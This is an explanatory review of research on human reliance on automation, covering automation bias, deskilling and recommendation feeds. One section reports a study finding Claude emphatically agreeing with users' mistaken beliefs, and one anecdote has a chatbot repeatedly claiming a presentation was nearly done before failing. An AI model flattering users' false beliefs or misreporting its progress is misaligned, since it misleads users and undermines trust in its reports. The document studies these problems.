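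When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right model went on to persuade them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues count the two models as equally persuasive. Participants relied heavily on the models from the start and cut back only after evidence of mistakes.

The questions were so hard that students in a preliminary test got 47% right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. People who knew so little could hardly notice that the model was wrong. Jones and colleagues mention earlier research in which people did adjust to a poor human adviser without feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much worse than their own. So the result applies best to questions that users know almost nothing about, and people have good reason to ask a chatbot such questions.

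Bad advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when participants had a financial reason to be accurate. But the researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, and they leave open whether usually correct advice would have the same effect.

One possible remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, reports that this reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such measures failed.

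### When people abandon a good algorithm

People can also trust a machine too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants choose whether to base their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, either their own or another person's. The forecasts included how well business-school applicants would do as students. Participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

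In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers let some participants adjust the model's forecasts. Far more people then chose to use the model, even when they could change each forecast only slightly. The size of the change allowed made little difference, so participants seemed to want some control over the result but not necessarily much.

Limiting users to small adjustments improves accuracy because it stops them from ruining good forecasts, but it also limits how far they can correct bad ones. If a model's forecast is 40 points too high and the user may lower it by only five, she feels involved, but the forecast is still 35 points too high. An adjustable output can therefore make people more willing to rely on a system without giving them much control over it.

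The same person can show automation bias at one time and algorithm aversion at another. Before people see a machine fail, they often prefer its advice to a human's, which researchers call algorithm appreciation. Jones and colleagues found something similar in their fourth experiment, where participants trusted language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Aversion tends to appear once people have seen the machine make mistakes and have an easy alternative, such as their own judgement. Dietvorst's participants, for example, saw each forecast next to the true outcome. Automation bias is more likely when mistakes stay hidden, checking takes effort, and other work is waiting. A radiologist who misses a cancer because the software missed it may not find out for years, if ever.

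### Reliance and overreliance

Psychologists call relying on automation too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse". *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces these terms to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Victor Riley. The paper treats overreliance as a behavior and trust as an attitude. For example, a programmer who distrusts an assistant may still paste in its code because she is short of time.

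A common definition of overreliance is adopting an output that is wrong, or delegating something one should not. The first half of that definition is too broad for judging whether a person has behaved sensibly. Suppose a program is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor working alone is right in 80. If she cannot tell the good advice from the bad, she should follow all of it, and she will make 10 mistakes instead of 20. An experimenter who looked only at those 10 cases would find that she followed wrong advice every time.

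Checking a program's answers helps only if the user corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose the program gets 90 of 100 cases right, and she corrects five of its ten errors. If she also replaces five of its correct answers with wrong ones, she gains nothing. To improve on the program, she must wrongly reject fewer than one in 18 of its correct answers. Overreliance becomes worrying when she could have checked that well with reasonable effort but did not.

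By this standard, Shaw and Nave's participants did better than the word "surrender" implies. The chatbot in the first experiment was wrong about half the time, yet people who had it averaged about 51% correct, compared with 46% for those who worked alone. If they had used it the same way regardless of its quality, any chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would have improved their accuracy. Worryingly, their confidence rose from 65% to 77%, about twice as much as their accuracy, and did not clearly fall as the chatbot gave more faulty answers.

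*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* shows the same split among radiologists in training. They sometimes changed a grade because the AI's output pointed to something they had overlooked, which suggests that they looked at the image again. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI over their first judgement, even though it had given them nothing new to examine.

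A doctor does not lose control just by following advice that is usually better than her own judgement. She still decides what she wants for her patient, and she achieves it more often. She loses control if she can no longer tell when the advice has become unreliable, or if she can tell but can do nothing about it. Whether she keeps the skill to work without the program is a separate question.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

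Experiments that score advice as right or wrong cannot cover someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful deference in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm.

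A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest from none to severe on each kind of potential, such as the potential to distort beliefs. Claude failing to correct a mistaken statistic would count as mild, for example, and Claude confirming a user's delusion about a government plot would count as severe. Opus 4.5 also graded warning signs, such as emotional attachment or treating Claude as an authority.

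The most common severe category was potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018%. Some users in the second group had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it.

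Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day behaved like Claude, about 76,000 of those conversations, or less than 0.1%, would have severe potential for distorting beliefs. One person may account for dozens of these conversations, so the number of people involved could be much smaller.

In most of the belief cases, unlike the pharmacist's, the user brought a suspicion, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on the agreement. Claude seldom invented a falsehood that the user then accepted. People are unlikely to check advice that matches what they already think, so this pattern may be harder to interrupt than ordinary automation bias.

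In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which a user had evidently taken on a false belief, presumably because the user had not noticed the mistake. Ratings were below average where users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, often with signs of regret. Companies use human ratings to train chatbots, so this preference could make the problem worse. However, Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found that it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

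Sharma and McCain did this research at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and used Claude models for the grading, so the graders may share the blind spots of the chatbot they graded. More than 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of the human judges' grades, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale, since a model that graded every moderate case as severe would pass it. Outsiders cannot inspect the conversations, but Sharma and colleagues published their grading instructions so that other companies could run the same analysis.

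Anthropic has an interest in low numbers, and two features of the method also push them down. The first filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and graders who see one conversation at a time cannot spot a user who returns every day for instructions. But the team also published findings unflattering to Anthropic, including an apparent rise in moderate and severe cases between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether the rise reflected a change in Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings. The 0.076% is best read as a rough order of magnitude for one product in one week.

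### Why errors do not drive people away

Many people keep using chatbots after seeing them fail. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) used video diaries and long interviews at home or at work to study 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all of them daily chatbot users. Most said that using AI had made them better able to shape their own lives, and those who felt this barely changed their habits after an error, even a serious one.

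A business owner, whom the researchers call Rhonda, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she credited it with helping her leave a religious cult. An American medical student said his chatbot "isn't supposed to be reliable" after it gave him a false figure in some investment advice.

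People who weigh errors against benefits in this way are still using their own judgement, and an experiment that records only whether they accept a wrong answer would miss their reasoning. Their account of the benefits is less reliable, because Beacock and colleagues recorded the gains people perceived and did not measure whether they had become more capable. Some participants feared that they were growing dependent or losing mental sharpness, and few felt more able to influence institutions or the technology. The researchers recruited active users, so they also left out people who had given up on chatbots after seeing them fail. Google, which sells a chatbot, funded the research through its Jigsaw unit.

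People with the least stable lives reported the largest gains. One woman, Angela, who had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends, described her chatbot as her nutritionist, adviser and "big sister". Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for disempowerment rose with signs of vulnerability, such as isolation or a personal crisis. If both patterns hold more widely, the people who value a chatbot most are often those with the fewest friends to tell them when it is wrong.

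## Does relying on automation destroy the skill needed to take over?

A doctor who relies on good software needs her own skill most when the software fails, and by then she may have lost it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before hospitals had such software. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by for emergencies.

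Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, whose job is then mostly to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill and a good understanding of the process, and both fade without use. When experienced operators change a plant's output, they make a few small adjustments and the output settles smoothly. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years only watching may have become a beginner again. Operators also take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than they did when they ran the plant by hand.

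He also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who responds to a sudden alarm has to act before he can get that feel.

Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who used to run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the most expensive operator training, because they rarely need anyone to step in and so give their operators the least practice.

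Her paper is a short argument with little data of its own. The word "deskilling" has since come to cover several things. A person may lose a skill, never learn it because a machine did the work during her training, or give it up because nobody needs it any more. To show that someone has lost a skill, researchers need to know how good she was before, and few of them have that information.

### Pilots

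Airline pilots are like Bainbridge's operators, since the autopilot does most of the flying and the crew takes over when it can't handle a situation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

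Handling skills can fade too. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hörmann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. But neither team had tested its pilots years earlier, so neither could show directly that any pilot had got worse.

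On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. The crew never understood that it had stalled. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

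The French air accident investigators reported in 2012 that the two co-pilots had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. If so, they had never acquired this skill, rather than losing it, since the autopilot normally did all the flying at that height. The design of the stall warning also misled them. It stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action.

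### Colonoscopists

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill after they start using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors called endoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge endoscopists partly by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

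The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The three months before and after also differed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different kinds of patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop.

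Budzyń and colleagues also report a detection rate of 25.3% for examinations with AI. The same doctors had achieved 28.4% before they had any AI, although the difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload could explain why they found fewer adenomas even with AI, but a loss of unaided skill would not. Budzyń and colleagues conclude instead that AI may look good in trials partly because doctors who use it get worse without it.

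About two-thirds of the shortfall came from the five women among the 19 endoscopists, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Their starting rate was unusually high, and such rates tend to fall when measured again. The number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change, but these were too rare for the study to rule out a real drop.

I also doubt that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose much skill in three months, and Budzyń and colleagues call such a change unlikely when they discuss other explanations. If AI was the cause, it more likely affected the doctors' attention. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. A doctor could presumably recover from that faster than from a loss of skill.

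*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when AI is taken away. Thirteen endoscopists in Norway worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, performing 5,013 colonoscopies in total. The experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The less experienced ones improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then dropped to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, that final rate was no different from their rate before AI.

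This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any effect may have worn off. The Norwegian figures are also uncertain enough that the experienced group's rate could have dropped to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

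*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal Endoscopy, describes a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues that followed one centre for three years. The study found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the research team included developers of the AI system. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI later did better, but the study included only six endoscopists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked across medicine for direct evidence of skill loss after AI and found only the Polish study.

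### Programmers and students

Researchers can more easily test whether AI stops people from learning, because they can pick a skill that nobody in the experiment has yet. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar code library for running several jobs at once. More than half had been programming for at least seven years. Half the participants could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

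The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had worked without it, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI users were not significantly faster either, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and today's coding agents would probably save more time.

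Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six patterns in how people used the assistant. Participants who had it write all the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Those who kept asking it to fix their errors took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Those who had it generate code and then asked questions until they understood it scored 86%. But only 26 people were divided among the six patterns, and they chose how to use the assistant, so the high scorers may have been more curious.

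The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin believe is why those programmers scored higher on the quiz. Bainbridge had made the same point about plant operators. She thought they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result. The programmers took the quiz right after a single session, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of real work. Shen and Tamkin did the research at Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant and had no commercial reason to want this result.

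Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, over a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so the study used likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly more slowly, by about 6% of the average gain. There was no clear slowdown among users who had qualified for contests that ban AI. Yao suggests that people who use AI to help them practise can still qualify, while those who have it do the work for them cannot. But good programmers also solve problems at the first attempt, and the timing of the change in practice style did not closely match the release of ChatGPT or of GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant.

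People can also learn from working with AI. Yao cites a study of call-centre workers who had been using an AI assistant. When the assistant went down, they still handled chats faster than they had before they started using it.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the study that has alarmed people most. They divided 54 people into three groups to write essays, one using ChatGPT, one using a search engine and one using no tools. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG), and the ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is coordinated. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

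People who let ChatGPT write their essays will naturally remember less of them, and weaker brain connectivity during an easier task isn't evidence of damage. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. Their connectivity was weaker than that of the people who had worked without tools. Vitomir Kovanović and Rebecca Marrone, education researchers at the University of South Australia, objected that the no-tools group had practised writing unaided three times, while the ChatGPT group was doing it for the first time. Practice alone could produce the difference. In a separate comment, Milan Stanković and colleagues criticised the small sample, the EEG analysis and inconsistencies in the reported results. The experiment shows that people engage less with an essay they don't write, but not that they become worse writers.

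None of this establishes how much people outside experiments are failing to learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that this is hard to find out because the controlled experiments that can measure learning are small, and companies' usage records, which cover millions of people, show only the work they produce with AI.

### Navigation

GPS has been widely used for longer than AI assistants. For *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in virtual mazes. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of them three years later, and spatial memory had declined more in those who had used GPS more in the meantime. The heavy users did not report a poorer sense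 of direction to begin with, which suggests GPS caused the decline. But people may misjudge their sense of direction, and 13 is a very small sample.

Losing the skill to navigate without GPS can be fatal for an Inuit hunter, while most city drivers would only make a few wrong turns when their phone dies. In *Satellite Culture* (2005), Claudio Aporta and Eric Higgs described how hunters around Igloolik, in the Canadian Arctic, found their way by the wind, the stars and the shapes that the wind carves in the snow. GPS helped them, especially in fog. But batteries fail in the cold, and a receiver that points straight to a destination does not warn of thin ice on the way. An older hunter could add GPS to what he already knew, while a younger one could travel far out without having learned to judge the ice. Aporta and Higgs relied on fieldwork and did not test anyone's skill, so they could not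 say how many younger hunters were in this position.

### When a lost skill costs control

Losing a skill also means losing control if a person will have to do the task without the machine, or judge whether the machine has done it properly, and nobody else can do that for her in time. Few people can still start a car with a hand crank, but this doesn't reduce drivers' control over their journeys. A programmer who forgets some of a language's punctuation also loses little, because the computer reports the mistake at once. But if she never learned to read the code her assistant writes, she can't tell whether it does what she asked, and the assistant is in effect choosing for her.

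Never acquiring a skill can be worse than losing it. An expert who is out of practice usually knows that she once did better and can retrain, whereas someone who never learned may not realise that anything is missing. Even if no individual's skill declines, an organisation can lose a skill when the people who have it retire and their successors have learned only to supervise the software. The organisation is then less able to deal with disruption, one of the four requirements for control that Chin and colleagues name.

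It is also hard to know in advance which skills people can safely give up. The United States Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars when GPS made it seem unnecessary. It brought the lessons back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack GPS.

### What keeps a skill alive

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if managers dismissed that idea. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly urged airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allowed.

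There is good evidence that skills fade without practice. In a 1998 review of 53 articles, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that performance dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. Mental tasks suffered more than physical ones, which fits what Casner's team saw in the 747 simulator. It is less clear how much practice is enough. Haslbeck and Hörmann found that recent flying predicts precision, which supports regular practice, but they did not assign pilots to fly more or less by hand, so practice may not be the cause.

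If AI did cause the Polish drop, regular manual practice may not be enough to preserve skill. Doctors did nearly half of the examinations without AI after it was introduced, far more manual practice than Bainbridge proposed, yet the detection rate still fell. One possible reason is that doctors usually don't find out when they miss an adenoma, so they practice without learning that they need to look harder.

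Practice also has to include surprises. In a 2013 experiment, Casner, Geven and Kent Williams found that airline pilots handled emergencies such as stalls well when these came up as they did in routine training, but responded more slowly and less consistently when the same emergencies came without warning. In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained two groups of ten pilots in a simulator, one with predictable problems and the other with varied and unpredictable ones. The second group coped better when a new problem surprised them. Twenty pilots are too few to settle how airlines should train, but the experiment is one of the few in this field to test a remedy directly.

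For people who are still learning, the design of the tool matters. Yao describes an experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with a standard ChatGPT interface. Their practice grades rose by 48%, but their grades in an exam without AI were 17% lower than those of students who had practised without it. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers also improved in practice, but did no worse in the exam. Because practice grades improved with both versions, teachers can detect the harm only by giving an exam without AI.

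Some failures happen too fast for even a well-trained person to respond. Bainbridge said that if a plant can fail within seconds, as some nuclear reactors can, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. She wrote that engineers should not build the plant if they can't build such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

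## Do recommendation feeds steer their users, and can users steer the feeds?

Pilots and radiologists use automation for tasks with a known goal, so somebody can check afterwards whether it worked. Someone who opens a social media app usually has no particular task in mind, and there is no correct list of posts to compare her feed with. The feed can therefore influence what she reads and believes, and how she spends her evening, without making an error she could catch.

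### How a feed gets its order

Recommender systems differ in their details, but most large ones go through the same steps when a user opens the app.

1. Gather candidates. Out of many millions of posts, the software picks perhaps a thousand or two. Some come from accounts the user follows and others from accounts that similar people like.
2. Predict reactions. For each candidate, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, watch it to the end or hide it.
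3. Score and rank. A formula turns those probabilities into one number per post, and the software sorts the posts by that number.
4. Show the posts with the highest scores.
5. Learn from the response. The software records what the user does, and the records improve its next predictions.

The formula in step 3 is often a weighted sum. If a company counted only likes and replies, it would be:

score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (reply weight × chance of a reply)

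Suppose a user could see three posts, and a like always has a weight of 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if reply weight is 1 | Score if reply weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| News report | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Political insult | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

When the company raises the reply weight from 1 to 5, the insult moves from last place to first, even though the user's tastes and the posts have not changed. The insult overtakes the photo once the weight passes 3.125.

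Real weights can be more lopsided than this. The code that Twitter, now X, published in 2023 gave a predicted like a weight of 0.5 and a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, 27 times as much. It gave a predicted report to the moderators a weight of minus 369.

Users affect the probabilities through what they click, while the company sets the weights. Users often influence their feeds by accident. For example, a user who replies to an insult to complain about it may get more insults because she replied.

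### Switching the algorithm off and on

To test whether ranking changes people, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. For three months, they replaced some consenting users' ranked feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a research summary from George Washington University, reports that these users spent much less time on both platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil language.

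Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Companion experiments, in which users saw less content from like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts, also found no change, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Guess. In *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (Nature, 2023), the computational social scientist David Garcia wrote that the results show the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarisation.

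But the participants had already used the ranked feed, many of them for years, and three months without it might not undo whatever it had done. In addition, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta's emergency measures around the election had reduced untrustworthy news in the ranked feed, so the users who kept it were not using the algorithm that Facebook ran in ordinary times.

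*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching users from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one, and the reverse. X let users choose between the two, and 76% of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people.

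About 1,200 of the participants had started on the chronological feed. Those who moved to the algorithmic feed ended up with more conservative views on current issues than those who stayed. About 25% of those who moved considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who moved were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively, and they gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime.

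Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. Among the roughly 3,800 people who started on the algorithmic feed, those who switched to the chronological one ended up with much the same views as those who stayed. This group was three times as large as the group that started on the chronological feed, so a small sample does not explain why the researchers found no effect.

The proposed explanation is that people keep following the accounts they find through the algorithm. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. If they had switched back, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had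 never switched.

People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to an algorithm. They were slightly older and better educated than the others and used X more. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for differences like these and got similar results, but they could not adjust for personality traits such as a stronger wish to be in control. The size of the effect is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 10.2 percentage points for the Trump question.

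The change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, and the algorithm had no measurable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side. It probably did more to strengthen people's existing leanings than to convert them. The study does not show that X's owner, Elon Musk, arranged the result. A company can shift political opinion even if it chose its algorithm's weights only to keep people scrolling, and Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before Musk bought the company.

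### Moving hostile posts up and down

Researchers usually need a platform's help to change its feed, and platforms rarely give it, as New York University's Joshua Tucker and Jenny Allen noted in a commentary described in CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues worked without the platform's help in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), using a browser extension to reorder posts on X before users saw them. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 presidential campaign.

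A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile content, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four of them. After three days of normal use, the extension moved flagged posts down in some people's feeds and added them to others' for a week. The control groups' feeds kept their original order.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025) reports that changing how many hostile posts people saw shifted their feelings towards the other party by more than two degrees on a 100-degree scale, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier version of the paper, people who saw fewer hostile posts finished the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more finished 2.5 degrees colder.

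Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. This comparison makes a two-degree change sound large, but the experiment does not show that the change lasts even three weeks. Anger and sadness changed by about four or five points on a 100-point scale while people were scrolling, but no effect on emotions was detectable in the survey afterwards. For people who saw fewer hostile posts, the confidence interval only just excludes zero.

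The extension moved about 85 hostile posts a day down the feed for the average user in one treatment group and added only 11 a day in the other, yet the two groups shifted by nearly the same amount. Perhaps a few prominent posts matter more than many that people would have scrolled past, or the estimates may be too imprecise to compare.

Across all groups, 74% of participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. The 74% figure includes the control groups, whose feeds kept their order, so it is not the exact share of people who missed a real change. But it suggests that a company could change its ranking weights without most users noticing.

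### Small effects on YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. The researchers built a video site, filled it with real YouTube videos, and changed the recommendations to produce "filter bubbles", in which every video agrees with the viewer, and "rabbit holes", in which each video is more extreme than the last. These changes affected what people chose to watch but had little effect on their political views. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments cannot rule out an effect that takes months.

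Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots instead. Each bot first watched the same videos as a real user, then followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule while the user kept choosing their own videos. The bots ended up watching less partisan content than the users they had copied. Manoel Ribeiro, one of the researchers, concluded that people who followed the algorithm at random would probably watch less radical content than they do now (quoted in Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*).

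This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube pulls unwilling viewers towards extremism. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm has no influence, because earlier recommendations may have helped form the real users' tastes before the study.

### Why the experiments disagree

The results seem to depend more on what the researchers changed than on how long the experiments lasted. Experiments of ten days and seven weeks on X changed attitudes, while three-month experiments on Facebook and Instagram did not. People who leave an algorithmic feed keep their habits and the accounts they follow, whereas people who join one see accounts that are new to them. Piccardi and colleagues also changed only the posts most likely to cause hostility. A chronological feed changes everything at once, and some of its effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, it showed users less uncivil language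 but more untrustworthy news.

The findings also depend on which outcome a study measures. Seven weeks of a different feed did not change party loyalty, which takes years to form, but opinions about a current news story change more easily. A result from X in 2023 may not apply to Facebook, where people mostly follow friends and family, or even to X today, since the company can change its algorithm at any time.

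All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's alone. If politicians and newspapers write angrier posts because angry posts rank well, people in both the treatment and control groups will see them, and the comparison will miss the effect. The experiments therefore measure how a feed influences individual readers, and may understate how ranking affects public debate.

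### Do people want what they scroll through?

A company can defend its ranking weights by pointing out that users keep coming back. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this defence in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) by asking Twitter users about individual posts. Twitter's algorithm selected more angry and hostile political posts than a chronological feed did, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger but may have created more of an echo chamber, because users also said they wanted posts from their own side.

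People may also use a product more than they intended. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers paid one group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that using them is partly a habit.

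Another group received a tool for setting daily time limits, which took effect the next day. Without being paid to, 89% used the tool, and the group's use fell by 16%, or 22 minutes a day. People who were doing what they wanted would have no reason to restrict themselves. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

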